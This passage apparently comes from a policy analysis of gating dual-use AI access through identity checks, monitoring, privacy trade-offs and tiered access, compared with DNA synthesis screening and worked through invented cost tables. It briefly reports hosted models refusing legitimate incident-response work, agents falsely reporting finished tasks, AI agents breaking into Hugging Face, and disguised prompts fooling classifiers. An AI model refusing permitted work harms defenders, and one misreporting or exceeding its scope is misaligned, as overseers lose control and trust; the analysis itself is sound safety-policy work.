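Carter and colleagues compared four sets of rules from 2024: a US framework, British guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity. For sequences of concern, they should also check the customer's legitimacy and get a written description of the intended use, which anyone can provide. The rules differ on government-issued ID and permits, which would be the hardest evidence to fake. Only the British guidance and the industry protocol call for government-issued ID for these sequences, and the international standard doesn't mention government permits.

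US guidance also lists warning signs, such as an unusual request for confidentiality or a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job. But suppliers have to develop their own criteria for refusing an order. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that this leads to inconsistent decisions, because suppliers tolerate different amounts of risk. Esvelt (2024), a biologist at MIT, told the US Senate that suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

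Esvelt's laboratory tested the screening system by sending disguised orders to 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* reports that obtaining the DNA needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus was surprisingly easy, even from companies that screen their orders. The screening practices tested date from October 2023, according to a report republished by UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska.

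According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), the orders came on behalf of an organization that does no laboratory experiments, and the delivery address was an office. Both details should have made the customer look odd, but only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

Suppliers have to verify a customer's legitimacy only after they find a sequence of concern, and most of the 36 companies apparently didn't find one. The test therefore doesn't show that all 36 examined this customer's credentials and accepted them. It provides more evidence about sequence screening than about the checks that should follow it. Similarly, an AI developer who asks for a credential only when a classifier detects a sensitive topic won't ask for one when the classifier misses the topic.

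The newer evidence is anecdotal. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* reports that in 2025 its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to a coworking space without being asked any questions. One fragment may pose little danger by itself, but the address alone should have prompted a question.

Until recently, US suppliers did all this voluntarily. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack is an executive at a company that screens its orders and would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

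On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

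The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NIST's part also depends on funding. Even so, the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Independent testing is the policy's most useful part for anyone designing access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what evidence they ask for, but outsiders can't tell from those descriptions how often a well-prepared impostor would get through.

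The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers. It is sensible to set both goals, because a company could meet the first by turning away everyone without a perfect set of documents.

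### After someone gets in

A check describes an applicant on the day they apply. Later, someone could steal the account, a colleague could borrow it, or the user could change jobs or intentions. Insiders are the hardest case, because everything on their application may be true. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that a malicious DNA customer may work inside a legitimate institution.

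When the entry check is strict, these later failures can matter more than the misusers it missed. The licence in the invented example admits five misusers and about 300,000 honest users. If thieves take over 1 in 10,000 of the honest accounts each year, they gain 30 accounts, six times the number of misusers who passed the check.

Better account security reduces the risk from stolen credentials. Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Someone who steals a key at a random point in that period can use it for three and a half days on average. Even the lowest tier stops allowing long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

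Whether a credential is being shared depends partly on who counts as the user. One person often orders DNA for a whole laboratory, so the person whose identity the supplier checked may never touch the material. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, an official US page, recommends verifying each recipient of a sequence of concern and recording every transfer. Similarly, in Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people who belong to the team named in its application.

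The developer relies partly on customers to report changes of purpose. OpenAI's biology customers may use the programme only for the activities in their approved application, and must report in writing if anything in it stops being accurate. Honest institutions will probably comply, but an insider with a new plan won't report it, so the developer also has to look at how people use the model.

Logs let a reviewer compare what Maria asked for with the job she described, and notice if someone starts using her account to attack a hospital. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, recommends monitoring trusted researchers' use of dual-use capabilities to detect stolen credentials and abuse. Logs also let investigators trace an attack back to an account. According to an open letter on DNA screening, republished by HEAL Security, people are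 less likely to misuse DNA if they know that others can trace it to them.

Monitoring also restores some of the strength that a fixed check loses:

> *c*_misuser = cost of getting in + P(caught) × penalty

Suppose the misuser's expected cost of $6,000 consists of $1,000 for false papers and a 10% chance of a $50,000 penalty. If better monitoring raises the chance of being caught to 20%, the total becomes $11,000, which is more than the $10,000 that access to the stronger model is worth. The better monitoring adds no forms for the honest tester to fill in. But the penalty doesn't deter someone the police can't reach.

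Revoking access once somebody notices a problem limits the damage. It can't take back what a misuser has already learned, but most projects need more than one answer, so losing access can still hinder them. AI developers have an advantage over DNA suppliers because they can monitor how a customer uses the model and end access at any point, whereas a supplier can't recall DNA it has shipped.

These checks are not reliable on their own. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cyber programme, states that the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with other safeguards. OpenAI also blocks content associated with weapons even for approved life science institutions. *BioTIER* (2026), the source of the test of harmful biology requests discussed earlier, recommends restricting material on the most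 tightly regulated pathogens even for verified users.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

The people with the best reasons to use a restricted model often handle the most sensitive information. A security tester's conversations may describe flaws that a bank hasn't fixed yet, and a drug company's may contain unpublished research. If the developer stores these conversations, a thief could steal them, a court could demand them, and the developer's reviewers could read them. A log that links real names to questions about pathogens could also make honest scientists look suspicious to someone who doesn't understand their work.

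Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme but exempts some organisations. The exemption suits a company with very sensitive data, but it leaves Anthropic with less data for an investigation if one of the company's employees misuses the model. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

The monitoring requirements also limit where people can use the programme. Amazon's Bedrock service, which resells access to models, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so only organisations with an exemption can join through it.

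How long to keep records depends on how quickly misuse comes to light. Someone usually notices a broken server within days or weeks, so the 30 days for which Anthropic normally keeps data from its Mythos models may be enough. A biological project could take much longer, and the eight years in the new DNA policy would cover nearly any investigation. But eight years of a scientist's conversations reveal far more than order records from the same period. A developer could keep account details for years and delete conversations much sooner, though investigators would then know who had access but not what those users asked.

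Wybitul suggests reducing the risk of surveillance by using systems such as Clio, an Anthropic tool that analyses patterns of use while protecting individual privacy. This should work well for spotting a new kind of misuse across many accounts, but to revoke a person's access, somebody still has to connect the misuse to that person's account.

### Letting someone else do the checking

A developer can rely on another organization to collect the evidence. Some companies already sell DNA suppliers a combination of customer and sequence screening, which AEI describes as "compliance in a box". Carter and colleagues recommend more automated identity checks and greater use of existing approvals from institutions and governments. A scientist could then pass one thorough check and use the result with several DNA suppliers and AI developers. But a person who deceived the checker would gain access to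 all of them.

Governments could go further and license the customers. Some commenters on the US guidance suggested an official list of pre-approved buyers, which would answer Esvelt's complaint that suppliers have nobody to ask. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that selling only to licence holders would severely restrict the market. That could happen if most honest customers lacked a licence, as most honest applicants did in the invented example above.

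Cryptography can reduce how much the developer learns. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for making AI agents accountable, builds on an existing standard called verifiable credentials. For a scientist, it might work like this:

1. Her university checks her identity and biosafety training, and issues a digital statement with a signature that nobody else can produce.
2. She stores the statement on her own device.
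3. When she applies for access, she reveals only the part that matters, such as "approved to work with dangerous pathogens".
4. The developer checks the signature against the university's public key, and checks a list of credentials that issuers have revoked.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user could use one to show that she meets a requirement without handing over the documents behind it. The developer would never need to see her passport, so nobody could steal a copy from the developer.

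The signature proves only that the university made the statement. The university may not have checked properly, and the scientist may have lent her device to someone else. The signature also doesn't make her intentions any easier to verify.

Full anonymity would also undermine monitoring. If the scientist could appear as a new person each day, the developer couldn't limit how much she learned in total or notice a pattern in her requests. A fixed pseudonym would solve both problems for one developer, but she could still spread her questions over several. Investigators would also need a way to link the pseudonym to a name. The university could keep that record and release it only under a court order. The developer would then know less about its honest users but would have to rely on the university to identify a dishonest one.

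## Comparing what each limit costs and prevents

Credential checks turn away some honest users and let in some misusers. Refusals, partial answers and approved output sets make the same trade in different proportions, so one formula can compare them all:

> net value per request = *u* × *V* − *p* × *g* × *L*

*V* is the value of a full answer to an honest user, and *u* is the share of that value they keep under the limit. (In the earlier comparison of answering and refusing, *u* stood for uplift.) *p* is the share of askers who are misusers, *L* is the loss when a misuser gets full help, and *g* is the share of harmful help that still gets through the limit. The formula omits a factor of 1 − *p* from the first term, which is very close to 1 when misusers are rare.

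The figures below are invented. *V* is 1 and one asker in 10,000 is a misuser. Bold marks the best policy for each size of loss.

| Policy | *u* | *g* | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 8,000 | *L* = 20,000 | *L* = 500,000 | *L* = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 1 | 1 | **0.90** | 0.20 | −1.00 | −49.0 | −199 |
| Partial answers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | **0.44** | 0.20 | −9.4 | −39.4 |
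| Verified users only | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | **0.36** | −0.60 | −3.6 |
| Approved output set | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.05** | −0.10 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Each policy is best for some range of possible losses. Allowing only an approved set of outputs gives up 90% of the value, which is far too much when the possible loss is 1,000, but at 500,000 it is the only policy that does better than refusing everyone. Refusing everyone is best once the possible loss exceeds 1,000,000.

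### When nobody knows the inputs

*p* and *L* appear in the formula only as a product, so a mistake about how many askers are misusers matters exactly as much as a mistake about how much damage one of them could do. With a loss of 20,000, a tenfold error about *p* in either direction changes the best policy:

| Share of misusers | Answer everyone | Partial answers | Verified users only | Approved output set |
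|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.00 | 0.20 | **0.36** | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −19.0 | −3.40 | 0.00 | **0.08** |

Underestimating the share of misusers is a worse mistake than overestimating it. A developer who answers everyone because they think misusers are 1 in 100,000, when the true share is 1 in 1,000, loses 19 per request. A developer who makes the opposite mistake and uses an approved output set loses 0.70. If the developer considers all three shares equally likely, verified access has the best average (0.25), while answering everyone averages −6.4. Uncertainty about *p* is a reason for some caution, but here it doesn't justify the strictest policy.

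Errors about *g* become more serious as the stakes rise. At a loss of 20,000, verified access remains the best policy as long as *g*, the share of harmful help that gets through, is below 0.1, five times the figure in the table. At 500,000, the approved output set is no better than refusal if *g* is 0.002 instead of 0.001, a difference too small for anyone to measure. In the earlier Bayesian example, half of misusers passed the identity check. With *g* = 0.5, verified access would score −0.60 at a loss of 20,000, worse than refusing everyone.

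None of the uplift trials compared the same model with and without its full safeguards, so they don't give a value for *g* either. The formula is more useful for identifying which fact would change a decision than for making the decision.

### Who bears the cost

The formula includes only the total, so it doesn't show which honest users lose out or how much each one loses. A *u* of 0.6 might mean that every honest user gets a somewhat worse answer, while a *u* of 0.4 might mean that four in ten lose nothing and the other six lose everything.

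Refusals sometimes block defenders in the middle of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. To do this, the team had to give a model large amounts of real attack code and commands, and the hosted models it tried first blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

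The refusals delayed Hugging Face, but it still got much of the benefit of a model's help because it had a substitute and the hardware to run it. Running the substitute on its own machines also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

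Trusted access would have solved this problem only if the company had obtained it beforehand. The intruders moved through several of its systems over a weekend, so even the two-day wait that Anthropic aims for in its lowest tier would have been slow.

Refusals may disrupt automated defences more than they disrupt people. Campbell and colleagues, whose data came from 2024 models, point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished the job. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports a similar difference with Astra. When a safeguard flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review it, but when the request comes from other software through the API, the task stops.

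According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), high prices and changing access rules make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the leading US models consistently. These firms are frequent targets, with at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hitting a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

The same article reports that Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used software library, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview found one. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said most companies could start looking for bugs with cheaper models they already had. Aisle has an interest in the comparison because it sells an alternative to Mythos, and 18 flaws in one library are a small sample. Still, a firm that is excluded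 from a restricted model, like one that is given a fallback, loses only what that model can do beyond the next best one, which may be close to nothing for a company that hasn't fixed the problems it already knows about.

The benefit of a restricted model can be much larger for software that experts have already examined closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified all 81 flaws as high severity, and that several generations of leading models had already helped to harden the code. A small firm benefits without access to the model because it gets the fixes when it updates Firefox. Giving a restricted model to the people who maintain shared software can therefore preserve much more of its value than one would expect from the number of approved users.

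Anthropic's fund for open-source security is based on this idea. In August it offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help fix widely used projects, many of which depend on volunteers. This doesn't help a firm fix flaws in code that only it uses. Such a firm may be able to buy help from one of OpenAI's partner companies, which include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to Axios.

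Independent researchers can't easily get the same help through a supplier, because finding flaws is their own work. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. This account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's rules, under which an independent researcher with Blue faces the same safeguards on Astra as the public.

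The average can also hide the fact that a whole country is excluded. Suppose access requires a recognised biosafety certificate. Nine in ten honest users live in countries that have one, and 80% of them hold it. The rest live in a country without one. Overall, 72% of honest users get access, but nobody in that country does. If the developer approved half of the users there by hand, as Wybitul recommends, the total would rise only to 77%. A developer that judged the scheme by its average might decide that this small gain wasn't worth the effort.

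Government agencies are easier to admit. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that by November 2026 the company had given cyber models to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and that a Ukrainian ministry was using Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. A joint report from ENISA and the EU's incident response team described a review of 27 software projects using OpenAI's models and others. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. Similar teams in countries with no such relationship to OpenAI are missing out on this benefit.

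### What a misuser can get elsewhere

The formula so far assumes that a misuser has nowhere else to go. If an open-weight model already gives them a share *s* of the same help, the developer's answer adds only the rest:

> extra loss = (1 − *s*) × *L*

With *L* = 20,000 and *s* = 0.8, the extra loss is 4,000. Answering everyone then goes from the worst policy in the table to the best, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.52 for partial answers and 0.39 for verified access.

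Honest users can turn to open-weight models too, which reduces what they lose when a developer refuses. But they are less free to do so than criminals. A bank may forbid its staff to run a Chinese model, and a small firm may not have the machines to run any open-weight model. Criminals also need computing power, but they have no company rules to follow. This difference could affect the ranking of the policies, which would stay the same if open-weight models served both groups equally well, because *V* and *L* would then shrink in the same proportion.

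Policy could widen this difference. Some people in the United States want to ban Chinese models because they might contain hidden flaws or undercut American companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help it. The attackers would presumably have ignored the ban.

How much help a misuser can get elsewhere depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of this gap for cybersecurity in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and concluded that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

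The institute's first test gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was new. A lag of "4 to 7 months" therefore describes GLM-5.2 well but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro is behind on long attacks.

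The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. However, the simulated network had no defenders watching it, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that made a large jump in April 2026, open models of similar ability would have been expected between August and November. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump, and says the estimate applies only to cybersecurity. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. Neither figure measures how much help with biology a misuser could get from an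 open model.

A limit on a leading cyber model may therefore do more to delay misuse, by some months, than to prevent it. The institute calls this delay preparation time. A few months can be very useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can use them to fix flaws permanently. Defences against a pandemic usually take longer to build, so the same delay may achieve less.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a stronger conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue". He is largely right about such tasks, where the formula's *s* is close to 1, and reading an attacker's log was evidently one of them. His argument doesn't cover tasks that only the newest models can do, which are also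 the ones developers most want to restrict.

### How many defenders to admit

A delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to fix flaws. If defenders with access to a leading model fix 10% of their remaining flaws each month, and those without access fix none, the first group will have fixed 34% of its flaws after four months and 52% after seven. If only a fifth of defenders have access and flaws are spread evenly among all defenders, 7% of all flaws will have been fixed after four months and 10% after seven.

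This is the basic case for wide access, and AI companies accept much of it. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for a surge in AI-powered defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). They said it should happen during a narrow "defenders' window". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* repeated the argument in October. The companies have differed over how many people to give access before the window closes.

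SecurityBrief UK's *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (2026) described Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches in April as sharply different. OpenAI wanted to verify large numbers of defenders. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that running a model with fewer safeguards adds risk from misuse and from the model's own behaviour, but thought broad access for defenders was worth that risk.

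Anthropic's Project Glasswing first gave model access to a small group. The members' fixes reach millions of people who never use the model, so the first few dozen members probably add more value than the next few hundred. A small group is also easier to monitor. A developer that starts too cautiously can admit more people later, but it can't undo misuse after admitting too many.

Widening a programme raises both *u* and *g*, and the dispute is largely about which rises faster. Take a developer that could relax its checks so that honest users keep 60% of the value instead of 40%, while the harmful help getting through rises from 2% to 5%. With one misuser in 10,000 askers, the change is worthwhile if

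> *L* < 0.20 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.03) ≈ 67,000

That would favour giving many people access to models for reviewing code, but only a small group access to tools that could disable a power grid. It also explains why both companies could be right about different models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved closer together. Anthropic opened its verification programme to many more organisations and included Mythos models. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it wanted models like Astra deployed "responsibly and broadly", but it first limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers. It did much the same with GPT-6 Cyber in November. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that a limited number of Daybreak Red customers would get the model first, and Help Net Security reported that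 OpenAI planned to extend it to the whole Red programme. Both companies now release their most dangerous models to a small group first and then expand access, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly to expand.

Some critics think any such programme is too slow. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" and are the quickest way to equip defenders who aren't big companies. His business depends on open models, but he had also just had to use one to defend it against an attack. The programmer Simon Willison similarly treats that attack as the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. However, a general policy of open release would give attackers the models on the same day as defenders, ending the delay they now face.

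### Who decides

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls the two developers a new centre of power in the security industry. By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and more than 200 companies and governments had access. A security firm that gets a leading model may be able to find flaws and build products that its rivals can't. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools, so they sometimes decide which models a competitor can use.

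Developers' incentives also differ from society's. A developer earns money from honest users, but most of the damage from misuse falls on other people. If it bore only a tenth of a loss of 20,000, it would act as though the loss were 2,000. Answering everyone would then look like the best policy, with a score of 0.80, although the true score is −1.00. Reputation and the threat of regulation give developers reasons to prevent misuse, and the two companies' many false alarms suggest that they don't ignore harm to others. A government official has the opposite bias, because people will blame him for an attack but won't thank him for the work a model made possible.

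Users also depend on terms that the company can change. In late October OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use data from their sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared their work would train models that competed with them. Johnson reports that Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, later said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. This may have settled the matter, but members had little bargaining power because they couldn't get the same model anywhere else.

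The companies reply that selection is a temporary safety measure. Anthropic says it has always aimed to extend Mythos-level defence to as many defenders as it safely can. OpenAI points to its identity checks, monitoring and rules on approved use. Anthropic's published criteria are the better answer, because a rejected firm can at least see what evidence it lacked. But the criteria let Anthropic withdraw access at its sole discretion.

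If private companies shouldn't decide, the government is the obvious alternative, and it tried this in June 2026. After the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

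OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. It also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its reason, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, was that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

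It isn't clear who chose the partners. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but they couldn't say how the White House approved the customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration had approved a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The official cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models.

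OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI seems to have had no legal obligation to agree to the request, but it had good reason to, because the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market.

Many defenders disliked the government's role more than the companies'. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions on Anthropic. The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that no fix would leave the model equally useful to defenders. Anthropic later added a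 classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests, which supports her argument. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a different objection from Sacks, who warned that restricting access undercuts the administration's own strategy for winning the AI race.

A government has some claim to a role, because it may know which groups are planning attacks and voters can remove it. Anthropic already reviews applicants for its highest cyber tier together with the US government. But the process in June was less transparent than the companies' own programmes. When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital in another country couldn't tell from that statement whether it would qualify next time. Published criteria, reasons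 for a refusal and some way to appeal would improve the decision, whether a government or a company makes it.

### Combining the limits

A developer doesn't have to choose one policy for everyone. It can give the public partial answers and give verified users full ones. Using the invented figures from before, 40% of the honest value belongs to people who can verify themselves, and they keep all of it. The rest keep 60% of theirs:

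> *u* = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

Misusers who pass the check account for 2% of the potential harm and get full help. The others get the partial answers, which carry 20% of the harmful help:

> *g* = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 0.216

The same calculation works for a developer that gives the public an approved output set instead.

| Public gets | Verified users get | *u* | *g* | *L* = 8,000 | *L* = 20,000 | *L* = 500,000 |
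|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers | Partial answers | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −9.4 |
| Nothing | Full answers | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.60 |
| Partial answers | Full answers | 0.76 | 0.216 | **0.59** | 0.33 | −10.0 |
| Approved replies | Full answers | 0.46 | 0.021 | 0.44 | **0.42** | −0.59 |

At a loss of 8,000, adding a verified tier to partial answers raises the score from 0.44 to 0.59. At 20,000, partial answers to the public give misusers too much help, and giving unverified users only approved replies works better. At 500,000, all four combinations do worse than refusing everyone, because even the few misusers who pass the check cause too much damage.

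OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems resemble the third row of the table for most dual-use work. The public gets partial answers or a weaker model, and each higher access tier unlocks more. The table also suggests that a developer should set a separate default for each kind of request, because a single default for all of biology would be too loose for some questions and too strict for many others.

Limits can also act on the same request one after another. If three safeguards each let through 10% of harmful help and preserve 90% of the value to honest users, and their errors are independent, together they let through 0.1% of the harm and preserve 73% of the value. But a model's refusals and a classifier's decisions depend on much the same text, so a disguise that fools one is more likely to fool the other. An identity check uses different evidence, and someone who can write a deceptive prompt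 may not be able to pass it. Adding a different kind of check therefore usually helps more than adding another classifier.

Some safeguards remain even in the top tiers. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Cyber still has checks that block high-risk help and monitoring for actions the user hasn't authorised. In a test with a tempting but off-limits service, the model avoided it 99.93% of the time without extra safety instructions and every time with them. This helps keep an honest tester's agent out of other people's networks, but it does much less to stop a dishonest tester, who can tell the model that the victim's server is in scope.

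The right combination of limits also changes over time. Once open-weight models have a capability, restricting it prevents less harm but still hinders honest users, so a developer can open it to a wider tier of users or to everyone. Anthropic did something like this with vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1.

A few uses should stay forbidden in every tier. With the figures above, refusing everyone is better than giving full answers only to verified users once the loss passes 200,000. The loss from help with a weapon that could start a pandemic is plausibly that large. Other uses may cause smaller losses but have hardly any legitimate value. For example, almost nobody needs working ransomware for a legitimate purpose, so refusing to write it does little harm, even when the person asking has proved who they are.
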